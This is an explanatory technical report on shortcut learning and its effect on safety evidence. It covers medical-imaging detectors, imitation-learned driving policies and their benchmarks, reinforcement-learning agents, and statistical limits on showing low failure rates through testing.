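| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on new patients from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
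| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored internally, but none of that improvement carried over to Indiana. It is less certain that the network's performance there got worse, because Indiana supplied only 39 images with pneumonia, and the 95% interval for the score of 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730. The hospitals also differed in their patients and in how the researchers labelled the images, which limits what we can conclude about the original network by comparing sites. The artificial data sets are better evidence because they held most of those differences constant.

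Zech and colleagues distinguish this failure from over-fitting in the usual sense. They stopped training when performance on a separate tuning set stopped improving, and every score they reported came from patients outside the training data. They argue that if training had continued indefinitely, the network would have over-fitted and done badly on internal patients as well.

A model trained and used at a single hospital can still learn misleading features. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and one department's images were stored with black and white reversed. A network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The researchers noticed the difference in scanners only after looking through the images by hand.

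A shortcut can fail in use even if it works on test data from every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is often easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A network that detects the tube may score well on test data but could miss untreated patients in an emergency department. Zech and colleagues give this as a possible failure, and it resembles that of the sepsis score that rises after a doctor is already worried.

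### COVID-19 detectors

Two years later, many researchers who wanted to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another. A model could therefore use any consistent difference between the collections as a shortcut that predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) and tested it on images from elsewhere.

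DeGrave and colleagues followed common practice for their first data set, combining 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative images from NIH. Their second data set was meant to be fairer, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from the region of Valencia in Spain. They trained networks on each data set and tested them on both. The average AUROC values were 0.992 and 0.995 on test images from the same data set, but 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other. The Spanish data set did not prevent the problem, perhaps because its negative images came from a single hospital and its positive images from several, at different times.

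The team checked two other possible causes of the drop between data sets. The task itself might have been harder on the Spanish data, because its labels came from laboratory tests, whereas many of the published positive images probably showed clear signs of disease. But counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 did not close the gap. Replacing the large network with simpler models, including logistic regression on fixed image features, did not close it either.

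Direct changes to the images gave stronger evidence. In one pair of X-rays, the team swapped the letters or tokens that mark the patient's left or right side. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million with its original marker to about 50% with the marker from the positive image. This effect was much larger than chance would explain, based on a control that swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by more than 600. These are individual examples, but they show that medically irrelevant details could cause large changes in the output.

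The performance that remains on external data may also come partly from shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex in both data sets, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front. If either feature is associated with COVID-19 in both data sets, a network can use it as a shortcut and still pass the external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that external testing alone may not be enough, and that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

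Developers still report external tests as their main evidence against this kind of failure. *Ensemble localized patch residual convolution neural networks for pneumonia detection*, a 2026 paper, warns that results on test images from the same source "can be too optimistic". Its model, built on chest X-rays from a medical centre in Guangzhou, reached 93% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.94 on an independent public collection. That is good evidence against a shortcut that works only on the Guangzhou images, but it cannot rule out one that works on both collections. Testing for a shared shortcut would require changing the suspected cue, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

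### Why training tends to produce shortcuts

The 95% cue wins because it is more accurate in the development data. Networks can also learn a shortcut that is less accurate than the core feature, and part of the reason lies in how training divides the credit for reducing the loss. Let both the cue $x_{ij}$ and the correct answer $y_i$ be +1 for "person" and −1 for "no person", and let $p_i$ be the probability the model gives to the correct answer on example $i$. For a simple model that adds up weighted cues, each training step changes the weight of cue $j$ in proportion to

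$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)\, y_i\, x_{ij}$$

At the start every $p_i$ is 0.5, so this quantity is 0.45 for the shadow and 0.40 for the outline. Suppose the model then learns to follow the shadow with 95% confidence. The quantity for the outline falls to 0.076, less than a fifth of its original value, because most examples now have little loss left to reduce. Half of what remains comes from the 5% of examples where the shadow is wrong. A cue learned early can therefore slow the learning of every other cue.

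Which cue a model learns first depends partly on how simple the cue is. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to settle on simple rules even when a more complicated one would be more accurate. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this happens in one small case, where the correct answer depends on whether two inputs differ, a relation called exclusive or (XOR). Neither input is informative alone, just as a pedestrian's walking direction doesn't indicate danger unless we also know which side she started on. A third input agrees with the correct answer in most examples, and many other inputs are random.

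The XOR rule is always right and the third input is sometimes wrong, so a learner that selected only for accuracy would choose XOR. But the third input is useful by itself, and a two-layer network learns it first, at an exponential rate. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the third input then suppresses the learning of XOR. After as many training steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the third input, its accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third input is right and 0% where it is wrong.

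The theorem requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. With a fixed and large enough share of exceptions, simulations with 100 inputs had a better outcome. The network learned the shortcut first and XOR later, and some of its units came to represent one rule while others represented the other. It never completely forgot the shortcut. In a simplified model with a single unit, the true signal grows in proportion to

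$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of exceptions. Reducing the exceptions from 10% to 1% makes this growth about 4.3 times slower. For a developer, this suggests that a few people without shadows in the training data may be enough for the network to learn the outline eventually, but perhaps not before training ends. Real images are far more complicated than the XOR task, so these rates do not apply to them directly.

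Experiments also suggest that image networks often retain core features alongside the shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, created shortcuts, for example by blending a clearly visible handwritten digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph. The digit matched the photograph's class in nearly every case in the skewed training data, but was random in the clean data. One standard network had an error rate of 4.3% after training on clean data, and 25.3% on clean test images after training on skewed data.

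They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on clean data and others on skewed data. No single block was responsible for the shortcut. Earlier blocks mostly encoded the spurious feature, while later blocks mostly lost the core features. Across three image collections and four kinds of network, training only the last block on clean data removed between 67% and 88% of the extra errors, even though the other five had learned from skewed data. Much of the information about the core features was therefore still present just before the final decision, which some methods for removing shortcuts exploit. The exact pattern depended on the data and the type of network, so it does not identify one layer that developers could always repair. (Controllers that learn to drive from recordings can pick up spurious cues too, with the complication that their own actions affect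 what they see next.)

### Large models can memorise the exceptions

A large network can memorise the examples where the shortcut fails instead of learning the core feature from them. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this with two image collections in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, which is much more common among the women than the men. In Waterbirds, the task was to tell water birds from land birds, and most water birds appeared in front of water.

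They divided each collection into four groups, such as blond men and blond women, and measured the worst-group error, which is the highest error rate among the four. They also gave the groups equal total weight in training, so that a model that misclassified the blond men could not reach a low loss. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training data and 25.6% on the test data. Larger networks had no training errors and a lower average test error, but their worst-group test error rose above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best model large enough to fit all the training data.

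Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of examples a model has to memorise. Suppose the obstacle detector has 10,000 training images and is large enough to fit them all. It must memorise 1,000 exceptions if it relies on the outline, which is right 90% of the time, but only 500 if it relies on the shadow. Both solutions have zero training error, and training tends to find the one that requires less memorisation. A small model cannot memorise those 500 exceptions, so when they carry extra weight, it can reduce its loss only by using the outline.

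Simulations with 3,000 artificial examples support the explanation. When 90% of the examples fitted the shortcut, the best small model had a worst-group test error of 28.5%, while very large models levelled off at about 55%. Increasing model size did not raise this error when the exceptions were as common as the other examples, when noise replaced the spurious features, or when the spurious features were sufficiently noisy compared with the core features.

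Over-fitting and shortcuts therefore reinforce each other, and the usual measurements do not reveal this. Memorising the exceptions removes the training errors that would have revealed the shortcut, and the shortcut keeps the average test error low. The benefit Feldman attributes to memorising rare examples does not extend to the blond men, because the large networks fitted those in the training data using patterns that did not apply to new ones.

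Using a smaller model does not always help. Sagawa and colleagues found that, without the extra weight on small groups, worst-group error was high at every model size, since even a small model can get a rare group wrong with little effect on its average error. This may be why simpler models did not help DeGrave and colleagues, who had trained theirs in the ordinary way to match published detectors.

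### Underspecification

Sometimes the development data give no reason to prefer one feature to another. Suppose the shadow and the outline are each right 90% of the time in development. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting values could produce one network that relies on the outline and another that relies on the shadow. Both score 90% on the test, but in operation the first still scores 90% and the second scores 50%. D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification in 2020. The training data, the loss and the test together do not determine which of several equally good models the developers will get. A stress test, which deliberately changes the conditions, can reveal the difference.

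Published papers usually describe how the researchers trained a model but don't supply the model. "There's a whole range of models that you could end up getting" from such directions, DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. In the COVID-19 study, the team therefore trained its detector repeatedly. The repetitions appeared practically interchangeable in internal tests, where the standard deviation of the AUROC was only 0.003 on one data set and 0.006 on the other. On images from the other source, the standard deviations were 0.04 and 0.05, roughly ten times as large.

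Some of this difference has causes other than the choice of features. Scores close to the maximum of 1 have little room to vary, and each repetition also randomly re-split most of the data into training and test sets. Even so, a standard deviation of 0.05 means that two detectors trained by the same procedure could easily score 0.65 and 0.75 at another hospital. A stress test of one version of an obstacle detector is therefore weak evidence about a retrained version, even if both have the same ordinary test score.

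## Driving and control policies that learn the wrong cue

A driving policy is a model that chooses actions such as steering and braking. Unlike an obstacle detector's output on a test image, these actions partly determine what the cameras record next. A cue that predicts a human driver's actions in recordings may therefore stop working once the policy is driving.

Developers often build driving and control policies by imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce an expert's actions. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning with recorded observations as inputs and the expert's actions as labels.

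### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In an open-loop test, testers give the policy recorded observations and compare its chosen action or planned path with what the expert did. The policy's output never moves the car. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions move a real or simulated car, and the next observation depends on them. Open-loop tests take few resources and can use recordings of real traffic. Closed-loop tests usually need a simulator.

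Tests on recorded driving and tests in simulation can rank policies in opposite orders. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network at Waymo on about 60 days of human driving to plan a path from a top-down drawing of the road, the traffic lights and other road users. One version only imitated the human drivers. The full version also trained on artificially disturbed paths, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. On 10,000 recorded examples, the imitation-only version stayed closer to the human path. The team then ran 20 simulations in which the car approached a bend off-centre and pointing slightly the wrong way. The full version recovered in all 20, and the imitation-only version in none.

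### How small errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on how bad this can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ in the situations the expert visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the expected total cost $J$ over $T$ steps satisfies

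$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The extra error can grow with the square of the driving time because one mistake may lead to situations absent from the training data, where nothing limits further mistakes.

Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second and disagrees with the expert once in a thousand. An open-loop test on a one-minute recording would show 0.6 mistakes on average. In closed-loop driving, suppose the first mistake takes the car off the familiar path and every later action is wrong. A one-minute drive would then contain about 149 mistakes on average, and a two-minute drive about 502.

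Most driving is more forgiving, because a good driver can correct a small error. If one mistake adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself visits. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, reduces that error rate. The policy drives, the expert labels the resulting situations with the right actions, and the developers retrain the policy on all the data collected so far, repeating the cycle several times. The team tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., where mistakes are harmless. Using it with a real car would require letting a partly trained policy drive into dangerous situations.

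### The brake light on the dashboard

Causal confusion occurs when a learned controller treats a correlate or consequence of the right action as its cause. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with a camera that records both the road and a dashboard indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on these images can learn to brake when the light is on, even though the braking causes the light. If the dashboard is hidden, the same network has to base its braking on what is visible on the road, such as a pedestrian.

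An example with invented numbers shows why training would favour a policy that relies on the brake light over one that relies on the road. Suppose the driver brakes for 5 seconds in every 50, and the camera records ten images a second. The light in each image shows whether the driver was braking a tenth of a second earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in only two of every 500 images, when braking starts and when it ends, so it is 99.6% accurate. A policy that uses the road and is 98% accurate has five times the error rate. But when the first policy drives, the light is off at the start and comes on only after the car brakes, so the car never brakes. Testing the policy on more recordings would not reveal this failure, because it would still be 99.6% accurate.

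In the notation of causal inference, behavioural cloning learns $P(A \mid X)$, the probability that the expert takes action $A$ when the recording contains observation $X$. A driving policy needs $P(A \mid do(X))$, the probability that the expert would take that action if someone set the observation to $X$. The two differ for the brake indicator, because switching it on by hand would not make the expert brake.

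De Haan and colleagues tested how seeing an expert's previous action affects policies trained to imitate that expert. They used three Atari games and two simulated control tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and making a one-legged robot hop. The games showed the previous action as a small number on the screen. In the comparison condition, the control tasks had random noise in its place and the game images had nothing added. Both conditions used the same networks and demonstrations, and every policy had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. Policies without the previous action approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies with it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had the lower validation loss but scored worse when it played.

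De Haan and colleagues take their driving evidence from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's past positions as an input. The policy with past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better, but it drove only about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. De Haan and colleagues consider this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic settings. The result is consistent with causal confusion, but nobody had removed the suspected cue while leaving the rest of the history in place. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some researchers reject the causal explanation and blame distribution shift caused by the policy's own feedback.

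### Searching for the right inputs

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find out by experiment which subset drives best. Let $G$ be a list of ones and zeros that marks each input as visible or hidden. The policy is

$$\pi_G(X) = f(X \odot G,\; G)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each input by its entry in $G$. Training uses random choices of $G$. Afterwards, the policy runs in the environment with different subsets, and a linear regression estimates how much each visible input adds to the total reward. This avoids having to test all $2^n$ subsets of $n$ inputs.

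On the two control tasks, a few dozen runs were enough to identify the true causes and restore most of the lost performance. For the Atari games, the team first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. The method then did as well on Pong and UpNDown as a policy that had never received the previous action, and it improved the results on Enduro. A second version, which used the expert's choice of action instead of measured rewards, worked on the control tasks but failed on the Atari games.

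De Haan and colleagues' method assumes that each input is either a cause or a distraction, and performance fell when they mixed the inputs of the hill-climbing task together. The policy also has to drive with some subsets of inputs that contain the brake light but not the pedestrian, which is acceptable in a simulator but a problem on the road. The researchers say they validated the method only in settings simpler than the realistic ones that worried them. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid both expert queries and rewards by varying the state in which each run begins, but they too tested their method only on simple simulated control tasks.

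### Why past motion invites copying

Driving policies in real cars usually receive the current speed or the last few seconds of movement, though rarely an image of the brake light. Both inputs reveal what the driver has just been doing, and because drivers usually keep doing the same thing, a policy can learn to repeat the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Its remedy needs only recorded data and no test runs, because the misleading cue is known in advance to be the previous action.

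If a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light, a camera taking ten images a second records 300 images at zero speed, and the driver presses the accelerator in only the last of them. The rule "if the speed is zero, stay still" matches the driver's action in 299 of the 300 images. A policy that follows this rule will never move again after its first stop, because staying still keeps the speed at zero.

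Codevilla, López and colleagues found this fault in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and called it the inertia problem (*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, 2019). They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by a program with full knowledge of the simulated town. They counted a trip as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least the last 8 seconds before the time limit. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data, and on most tasks the best policies were trained on only 10 hours. They attribute this to the extra hours mostly repeating common behaviour, which strengthens the link between standing still and not accelerating.

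A policy that sees a single image needs the car's speed to decide whether to accelerate or brake, so removing the speed input is not an easy fix. Codevilla and colleagues kept the input and trained the network to predict the speed from the image as well as to drive, so that it would learn visual signs of when cars move. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the share of successful trips from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In regular traffic it made almost no difference (54% and 56%). Even with this training, some cars stopped and did not move again.

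The team also found underspecification. Two of its networks differed only in their random seed, but one hit other vehicles more often and the other ran out of time more often because it kept stopping.

Bansal and colleagues expected a similar fault in ChauffeurNet, which receives the car's positions over the previous 8 seconds. In the recordings, a car approaching a stop sign is already slowing down, so the network could learn to stop only when the car has been slowing down, and would then never start to slow down when driving on its own. The team therefore removed all but the current position from a random half of the training examples, which forced the network to use other inputs to determine when to stop. The full version later behaved correctly in all 40 simulations, 20 with stop signs and 20 with the signs erased, and it also drove a real car.

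That is good evidence that the finished network responded to stop signs, but weaker evidence that deleting past positions helped, because every version the team compared had trained that way, including the imitation-only one. De Haan and colleagues tried a related method that randomly hides inputs during training. It helped on their two control tasks, though less than their own search did, and on only one of the three Atari games.

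### Driving without cameras on nuScenes

Benchmarks can also reward copying. Many researchers have tested driving policies on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, by having them predict the car's path over the next three seconds. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network, Ego-MLP, without camera images. Its inputs were the car's ego status (speed, acceleration and yaw angle) and a driving command such as "turn left". They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two well-known camera-based planners, each with and without ego status.

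| Planner | Average distance from the human path | Planned collisions | Planned paths that cross the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras and ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras and ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

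Ego-MLP, a network with no view of the road, did as well as the leading planners on distance and collisions, the two measures then in common use. One reason is that 73.9% of the data is driving straight ahead. The measure in the last column, which Li and colleagues added, shows some of what Ego-MLP lacked.

They also fed blank images to the version of VAD that uses ego status. Its object-detection score fell to zero, but its average distance error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they instead halved the speed it received, the error rose to 3.19 metres. Part of that increase is expected, because any sensible planner would plan a shorter path for a slower car. The cameras did contribute something, since blank images raised planned collisions from 0.33% to 0.54% and paths across the road edge from 2.47% to 3.71%.

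The speed and acceleration in these tests came from a human driver who could see, so the results do not show that a car can drive without cameras. If the driver had begun to brake for a pedestrian, the deceleration would reveal it. A low error on nuScenes therefore does not show that a planner has noticed the traffic. Distance error and collision rate on nuScenes are nevertheless the main measures for planners of this kind, according to *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026).

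### Closed-loop results from 2026

Newer benchmarks are designed to prevent this. NAVSIM scores a four-second plan, made from a moment in a real recording, on whether it avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress. Bench2Drive runs closed-loop tests on 220 routes in CARLA, each built around one difficult situation, such as a car cutting in.

In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested how much of each score depends on seeing the current traffic. They replaced a planner's camera input with stored features from earlier drives through the same place. These features contain the road layout and hints of how busy the place usually is, but nothing about the cars and pedestrians there now. All three versions in the table received the car's own speed and its route command.

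| Other input | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive routes completed without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 93.7 | 61.0 | 30.5% |
| Memories | 91.1 | 34.7 | 9.5% |
| Neither | 72.9 | 11.6 | 2.4% |

On NAVSIM, the planner needed little information about the traffic. In most of the cases the team examined where the memory version stopped at a red light or a crosswalk, the human driver had already begun to brake, and the planner only had to continue. It also drove cautiously in places where traffic is often dense. Bench2Drive routes start with the car standing still, so its initial motion provides no clue, and they last long enough for mistakes to matter. The comparison shows what the benchmarks reward, but it does not prove that the version with cameras ignores them, and the 26-point difference on Bench2Drive suggests that it uses them.

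*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published Bench2Drive results for 15 planners. The best recent planner completed 71% of the routes, up from 15% for VAD and 16% for UniAD. Across seven planners, the distance error in open-loop tests had no significant relation to the closed-loop driving score. NAVSIM scores predicted the closed-loop score much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners.

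Closed-loop scores also need checking. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) tested a program that ignores all sensors, drives at 5 metres per second and steers towards the next point on the route. On ten Bench2Drive routes, it scored 48.6, compared with 53.4 for UniAD and 52.4 for VAD. Part of UniAD's score came from the benchmark's own controller, which often replaced the planner's steering. Without these replacements, UniAD scored 19.8, while VAD's score stayed the same. The benchmark's comfort rating also rewarded cars for standing still. Across eight recent planners, it correlated at 0.97 with time spent stationary, and the planners that got stuck most often received the best ratings.

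Some current planners get stuck, but the inertia problem, in which the planner copies the car's current speed, is only one possible cause. Others include an obstacle that the planner cannot find a way around. A driving score combines all of these causes. To measure the inertia problem, testers would have to count the cases where the car stays stopped with a clear road ahead, then change the speed input to see whether it moves off.

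Researchers don't regard the problem as solved. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026) calls causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning". It adds that each form of the fault has needed either its own fix or expensive expert labelling, as in DAgger, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another. Planners that include a language model often score better in closed-loop tests, but *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) says it is unclear whether they reason about causes or rely on shortcuts in the language.

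Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators and recordings. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a car maker's account of its own system, reports that the company's closed-loop simulator ranked six versions of a driving policy in the same order as real-vehicle tests did, for both dangerous lane changes and late braking. This offers some reassurance about simulators, but six versions of one company's policy are too few to show that simulators in general can be trusted.

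### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, so it trains in closed loop from the start. It can still over-fit its training environments or learn the wrong cue. The standard examples come from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character crosses computer-generated levels to reach a coin. In 2018, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI found that agents trained on a fixed set of levels did worse on new ones, even when the set contained thousands of levels. Langosco and colleagues later trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end, so reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

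A language model can learn a similar shortcut when choosing tools. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. In one version, they put a meaningless tag resembling a web-index reference in front of every factual question. They then added the tag to school mathematics problems, where searching is useless. Searches rose from 0.9 to 40.1 per 100 problems. Accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so a tester who checked only the answers would probably have missed the change.

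The shortcut appeared only for the tool the model had learned to use well. The model's accuracy on factual questions rose during training, but it made little progress in mathematics. Tags resembling computer code caused few unnecessary attempts to run code. These tags also had little effect when the team attached them to the factual questions, so the meaning of the tag mattered too. With another cue, the effect was clear when at least 80% of the training examples containing it were factual questions, and it almost disappeared at 70% or below. The team removed the shortcut by having a second model judge every tool call and deducting reward for unnecessary ones.

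CoinRun is a game, and the tool-use study is a laboratory experiment with planted cues, one small model and a single training run per condition. Neither involves a safety-critical system, and the 80% threshold may not hold for other cues or larger models.

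## How much a test result can show about safety

Suppose an obstacle detector makes 50 mistakes on 10,000 fresh images, so its accuracy is 99.5%. Fifty of the images show someone crouching, perhaps a child picking up a ball or a driver changing a tyre, and the detector misses 20 of these people. The accuracy figure is correct, but it doesn't show that the detector missed 40% of the crouching people in the test.

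An overall error rate is a weighted average. If subgroup $j$ makes up a share $w_j$ of the test images and has an error rate $e_j$, then

$$\hat{R}(h) = \sum_j w_j\, e_j$$

Crouching people make up 0.5% of the test set and the detector misses 40% of them, so they contribute 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002 to its total error rate of 0.005. If it missed all 50 crouching people and did no worse on the rest of the test set, its accuracy would still be 99.2%.

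Reporting the subgroup separately exposes the hazard, but the estimate is less precise. With 20 misses among 50 people, the 95% interval for the true miss rate runs from about 28% to 54%. If the test set had contained only five crouching people, the detector would have had an 8% chance of finding them all. Dividing the data further makes the estimates even less precise. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as "at night" or "partly hidden", define 1,024 subgroups, so 10,000 images provide fewer than ten per subgroup on average. Someone who knows the hazards has to decide which subgroups matter, and training methods for reducing the worst-group error usually depend on that decision too.

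### Hidden subgroups in medical images

The labels often do not record the subgroup. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One of their examples is collapsed lung. Zech and colleagues had suggested that a network might detect the chest tube used to treat the condition instead of the condition itself. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on the public NIH collection of chest X-rays, whose labels record a collapsed lung but not a chest tube. A radiologist then marked the chest tubes in the test images.

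The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a tube and 0.77 for those without one. It therefore did worst on untreated patients, for whom a warning would be most useful.

A hip fracture detector had a similar weakness. It found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, so it missed subtle fractures about five times as often as fractures overall. Radiologists also miss subtle fractures more often, and would gain most from help with them. The detector may simply have missed these fractures because they are harder to see, so a low subgroup score can show where a model fails without showing whether it relies on a spurious feature.

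The team compared several ways of finding such subgroups. A specialist can list the important ones in advance and label the test images to match, but this takes time and covers only what the specialist thought of. The alternatives are to look for patterns in the model's mistakes or to use an algorithm to group images that the network represents similarly. Neither will reliably find a subgroup that has few examples in the test set, or one that the network represents the same way as the rest.

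### The rule of three

Testers who have chosen a subgroup and found no failures in it still need to know how high the failure rate could be. Safety engineers call each occasion on which a component has to act a demand. Suppose the component fails on each demand with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability of no failures in $n$ demands is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

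$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a component passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper confidence bound of $3/n$ on its failure rate. If the true rate were above $3/n$, testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below $3/n$, because that probability also depends on what the testers believed before the test.

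To support a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, a component has to complete 30,000 demands without a failure. One failure raises the number to about 47,400, and two raise it to about 63,000. A component that only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-demand test. One with a tenth of that failure rate has only a 74% chance. Developers who expect to pass therefore need to build something much more reliable than the limit requires, or plan a longer test that tolerates a few failures.

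### One failure in a billion hours

The same formula applies to hours of operation. Showing that a system meets a limit of one failure in a billion hours, typical for the most critical functions of an airliner, requires three billion hours without a failure. One copy of the system running day and night would take about 342,000 years to reach that total, and 10,000 copies would take about 34 years.

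In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined ways to avoid the impractically long tests needed to demonstrate very low failure rates. One is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, on the assumption that the versions will fail independently. Suppose two programs each fail in one of every 30,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 900 million hours. But if just 1% of one program's failures coincide with failures of the other, the pair will fail together every three million hours. Confirming that such coincidences are rare enough would take as long as testing the pair directly. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson in the 1980s, separately written programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures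 were independent. Training two networks on the same images adds another reason to expect shared mistakes.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by another method in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a tester should expect after a period without failures. If the tester begins with no preference among possible failure rates, the probability that a system with no failures in $t$ hours will survive another $s$ hours is

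$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 91% chance of surviving the next 100 hours, but only a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000. A much stronger prediction has to rest on what the tester already believed about the system, for instance from the quality of its design, and that belief needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini accept that software may be this reliable, but deny that anyone can establish it before the software enters service.

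A learned component does not always need such a low failure rate, because other parts of the system may catch its mistakes. If the system is allowed to fail once in a billion hours and a separate safeguard catches all but one in 10,000 of the component's failures, the component can be allowed to fail once in 100,000 hours. A hundred copies could complete the necessary 300,000 hours of testing in 125 days. This calculation assumes that the safeguard works as well on the inputs that make the component fail as it does on others. A second camera would not meet this assumption in fog, which would impair both cameras.

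### What driverless mileage can establish

Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, applied this kind of calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. They used 2013 US rates for human drivers to estimate how many miles a fleet would need to drive to support different claims.

| | Deaths | Injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
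| Miles without an event to show a rate no worse than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate a similar rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first two claims use 95% confidence, and the last also assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. At the time, the mileages needed for claims about deaths seemed out of reach, since a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

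In October 2025 NHTSA recorded that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July and was adding about two million a week. At that rate it would have reached about 245 million by early December 2026. The true figure is probably higher, because Waymo's fleet grew from about 3,000 driverless vehicles in November 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

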